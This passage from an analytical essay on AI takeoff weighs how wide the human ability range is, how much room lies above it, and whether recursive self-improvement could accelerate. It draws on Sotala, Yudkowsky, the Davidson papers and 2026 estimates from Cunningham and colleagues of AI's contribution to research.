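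Alexander thinks this leaves too much unexplained and offers several alternatives. One is that human brains evolved for other purposes and play chess very inefficiently. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer to run only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of blocks inside the game. Good players may be able to use more of the brain's power. But he notes that driving should suit the brain well, and self-driving cars still seemed to spend years better than the worst human drivers and worse than the best.

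Alternatively, the human range may really be wide. On an imaginary scale of animal intelligence, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that improved at a steady rate would then spend most of its time within the human range. But humans evolved from apes fairly quickly, so a wide range would also suggest that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works.

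Training probably explains much of the range in games. A commenter on Grace's article points out that the best chess players are both talented and highly trained, so the gap between them and beginners doesn't measure differences in general intelligence. A language model can likewise improve greatly at a task after a little specialised training. AI might therefore cross the range of general ability at a speed closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than the 49 years in chess suggest.

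Grace also considers whether brains benefit more from extra size than chess programs do from extra hardware. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, and its standard deviation is about 10% of the average. Doubling a brain's size would increase it by about seven standard deviations, implying a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. She estimates very roughly that this would be worth 300 Elo points in chess, compared with 30 to 60 points for doubling a program's hardware. The weakness of this estimate is that it extends a correlation among ordinary people to brains far larger than theirs. The correlation may also exist partly because other factors, such as childhood health, affect both size and intelligence.

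### The human range and the room above it

The width of the human range does not show how much room there is above it. AI Impacts says its evidence covers only the human range and the space below it. Checkers programs took about 40 years to go from amateur to world-class play, but Marion Tinsley was perhaps within 60 Elo points of perfect play. Chess programs took about as long to cross the human range and then gained more than 600 Elo points.

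Even in chess, the room above human level may be smaller than the human range. The human range, from a beginner's 800 to Carlsen's peak of 2882, is about 2,080 rating points. If the ceiling is between 3500 and 4000, as the computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimates, only about 620 to 1,120 points remain above Carlsen. That would make the human range about two to three times as wide as the room above it, the opposite of what Yudkowsky's picture suggests. However, draws compress ratings near the top, so equal numbers of points may not represent equal differences in skill.

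General ability doesn't have even a disputed ceiling like the one for chess. Chess has fixed rules and a best possible result from every position, whereas general ability covers tasks with different limits, including tasks people haven't thought of yet. An AI could be near the ceiling in checkers, slightly above people in forecasting and far above them in mathematics, and its average would depend on how we chose to weight each task.

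### How far expertise could be extended

One way to estimate the room above human level is to ask what limits human experts. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) draws on psychological research to argue that expertise consists mainly of recognising familiar patterns and mentally simulating what will happen in unfamiliar situations.

The psychologist Gary Klein found that these mental simulations are small, usually including about three causes and six steps. One of his examples is a professor who predicted how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism, using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. The forecast was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than the professor expected because the government hesitated to close unproductive factories. Less skilled experts considered two factors and ran no simulation.

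Computer models can already include thousands of variables. Sotala argues that an AI could build models that large while choosing the variables with an expert's judgement, then add a missing factor, such as a government's caution, whenever a forecast failed. It could also investigate several possibilities at once and share the results immediately, whereas human forecasters on a team have to read one another's notes.

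More variables don't guarantee better predictions. In the 2010 study of American football, adding the teams' identities and other details to the betting market's forecast didn't reduce its error. Sotala thinks superforecasters probably don't consider vastly more factors than other people. This suggests that choosing the right factors matters more than using many. If so, an AI might improve on people without enormous amounts of computation.

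Feedback limits human experts too. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants tend to perform well because they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. Intelligence analysts, parole officers and stockbrokers tend to perform badly because each case is different, or because the outcome is often unclear or impossible to predict. An AI could overcome some of these problems by learning from the records of far more cases than one person could see, but only where the outcomes were recorded and predictable.

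Sotala's other argument is that ability continues to pay off at the top of the human range. A long-running American study followed people who had scored in the top 1% on tests in their youth. Sotala compares the top and bottom quarters of this group:

| Outcome | Bottom quarter of the top 1% | Top quarter of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Earned a doctorate | 20% | 32% |
| Held tenure at a top-50 US university | 0.4% | 3% |
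| Earned a patent | 3.8% | 7.5% |

These differences should be small if ability stopped mattering somewhere below the human maximum. But people compete for tenure, so a slight advantage in ability can produce a large difference in who gets it. The figures are better evidence that small differences in ability matter in competition than that the best scientists are far from the ceiling.

The width of the birth canal, the energy that brain cells need and the speed of signals between them also limit human brains, regardless of how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful at the same point where these limits stop us. This is a good reason to expect some room above human level, though it doesn't show how much.

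### What chaos and missing information rule out

The main argument for a low ceiling is that many events are unpredictable no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that uncertainty builds up as predictions reach further into the future, until more computing power no longer helps. Sotala quotes his conclusion that this puts "a fundamental limit on our ability to make intelligent decisions".

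A ball in a pinball machine illustrates the problem. Suppose every bounce multiplies any error in its predicted position by five, and a prediction is useless once the error exceeds a centimetre. With a starting error of a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction fails on the third bounce, because 5³ is 125. Measuring the starting position a million times more accurately adds only

log(1,000,000) / log(5) ≈ 8.6 bounces

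In a chaotic system like this, each time we extend the forecast by a fixed amount, we have to multiply the accuracy of our measurements. Once a mind has worked out everything the measurements imply, more intelligence can't improve the forecast without better measurements.

Missing information can cause the same difficulty in history. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody in 1870 could have used the sex of those eggs to forecast the century, because it hadn't been determined yet.

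Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people may be far from reaching them. Before modern meteorology, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork, and someone judging by those forecasts would have thought the weather much less predictable than it is. A subject that looks chaotic to people may contain patterns that a better forecaster could use.

Acting well also doesn't require predicting everything in advance. A pinball player can watch the ball and respond with the flippers without predicting the whole game. Sotala argues that an AI without a complete plan could similarly adapt to events faster and better than its opponents. Even when an event such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 comes as a surprise, its consequences may be predictable, for instance whether the United States will threaten military action.

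These replies weaken Lawrence's argument for a general limit on intelligence, but it still applies to tasks where nobody can correct course later. For example, a government that has to decide today whether to build a dam can't wait to see the next thirty years of rainfall. Sotala's conclusion that the limits of prediction set no meaningful upper bound on AI therefore seems too strong for such decisions.

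### What happens when intelligence improves itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns on investment. He asks whether each improvement leads to a larger or a smaller one when an AI uses its intelligence to improve its own design or obtain more computing power.

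He illustrates the possibilities with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each one. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago k was only 1.0006, but the reaction still doubled every two minutes.

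Yudkowsky describes three corresponding outcomes for AI:

| Return on improvement | Argument for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Each further gain needs a multiple of the previous effort | Improvement fizzles out |
| k slightly above 1 | The world economy has long grown in roughly this way | Growth speeds up gradually |
| k far above 1 | AI can improve its own design, which people can't do to their brains | Intelligence increases explosively |

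A short calculation shows how the first outcome could happen. Suppose an AI that puts in w units of work gains ln(w) units of ability. With 1,000 units of work, it gains 6.908. If it adds that gain to the original 1,000, the result is ln(1,006.908), or 6.915, which is only 0.007 more, and further rounds add almost nothing.

Many of the gains in chess and persuasion follow a similar pattern, in which each fixed improvement in score requires multiplying the compute. Yudkowsky's main evidence that this pattern doesn't carry over to general capability is that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens as it had needed for the previous large step. He admits that this comparison is heavily simplified. Evolutionary time may also be a poor guide to the engineering effort an AI would need.

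The reactor also shows that the length of each cycle can matter as much as k. Growth was slow because it depended on the small fraction of neutrons that atoms released after a delay. With the same k but no delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that has to wait months for new chips or a new training run will improve fairly slowly even with strong feedback, but progress could be much faster if it can improve its software within days.

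### When each doubling gets faster

We can ask a more specific version of Yudkowsky's question about AI software. Software performance here means how much useful work AI can do with a fixed number of chips. Let r be the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling software performance also doubles the amount of research done each month. The next doubling then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the research goes twice as fast. The time it takes is therefore multiplied by

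2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the one before, and if r is below 1, each is slower. Small differences in r have large effects after many doublings. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
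| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years | 82 years |

With r at 1.2, the formula allows any number of doublings in less than five years. That can't happen, so r must fall or some other limit must stop the process. The total gain therefore depends on how far current software is from the best possible software.

Estimates of how much room there is above human level are mostly guesswork. For *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), Tom Davidson asked various people how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain, then had reviewers check the results. In the comments on the article, he calls these estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the range in the simulations should have been much wider. A wider range would make both very large and very small gains more likely.

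Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback from automating AI research could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. They base this on past rates at which research effort improved AI software. People did nearly all the research in that period, so those rates don't show directly what would happen if AI took over the research.

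### An estimate from September 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, test whether the feedback is strong enough now. They distinguish automating AI research from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. A company could automate all its research without this acceleration if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

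They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. The 6.5 is the number of index points AI gains when its algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.72). Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so doubling it halves the compute needed.

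Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. Each index point must then raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which at this threshold would double research effort.

Anthropic's own staff provide the evidence for the actual gain. In a survey, they estimated that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain per point was

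ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. It also measures only staff productivity, and research needs compute as well as staff, so total research effort should have risen by less than that. On these inputs, the true strength of the feedback is likely to be below 0.56.

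### How easily the estimate could change

The return to research is also very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves. Putting each into their formula, while keeping the growth of research effort the same, changes the threshold considerably:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
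|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. However, the two lowest estimates cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the others cover all the techniques developers use to improve models.

The gain per point could also have risen recently, even if it averages 9%. If AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last four, the gain over those four would be ln(2)/4, or 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published productivity figures detailed enough to test this, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

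*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar condition with a different model, in which feedback has to outpace the growing difficulty of research. It points out that AI could cross the threshold before any acceleration is visible, because the first few improvements would be only slightly faster than before. Progress can also be rapid below the threshold, for example if companies keep buying more chips.

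Two of the economics paper's authors describe its estimate as a loose first draft in a note from METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They find no overwhelming reason to expect acceleration to fizzle out, and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### How much AI already contributes

The measures of AI's contribution to research agree that it is growing but differ greatly on how large it is. Cunningham and colleagues report these figures:

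| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Survey of Anthropic staff, 2026 | about 4 times as productive |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times as many |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding by AI, over six months in 2026 | 100 times as large |

The later figures in the table are larger partly because they measure activity instead of progress. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without making models improve eight times faster, particularly if AI writes longer programs or if experiments are the slow part. OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending, and it may have started from a very small share. The surveys are closer to what should go into the model, but people aren't reliable judges of their own productivity.

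AI has also become better at deciding what to try next in research. In a comparison of research decisions at Anthropic, the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, and that this is speeding up its work. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Although Anthropic has reason to emphasise its progress, it says this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

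### Experiments, chips and data

The most common objection to runaway progress is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for the final training of its models and most of the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers sharing the same number of chips would soon be waiting for one another's experiments to finish.

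How serious this is depends on whether better researchers can learn more from each experiment. Eth and Davidson considered the cost of experiments and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, and concluded that there are possible ways around both. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu later tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a direct test in which companies randomly vary how much compute and research labour each team gets, though they acknowledge it would be expensive.

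Better algorithms may depend on having more chips. Some improvements help large models a lot but do little for small ones. One study found that algorithmic efficiency improved by 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest. If companies stopped increasing training compute, researchers might keep finding better algorithms but lack the chips to benefit from them.

More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve the models. This loop may keep compute growing, and it could keep progress accelerating even if software feedback alone is too weak to do so. It would be slower than software feedback because companies have to build data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

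### Low ceilings within AI research

AI research also consists of many smaller tasks, each with its own ceiling. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, even perfect optimisation can only double the program's speed.

A part of the process that AI can't improve will limit how much the whole process can improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls to 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55 of the original, so training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the first process needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the likely result a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back.

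They expect AI to accelerate checkable tasks first, such as software optimisation and mathematics. Success there might not improve what they call broad capabilities, the abilities that matter for most of the economy. An AI could become far better at raising benchmark scores without becoming much better at running a company or choosing which research problems matter. But a narrow system might discover a method of learning from far fewer examples, which could improve AI at everything else.
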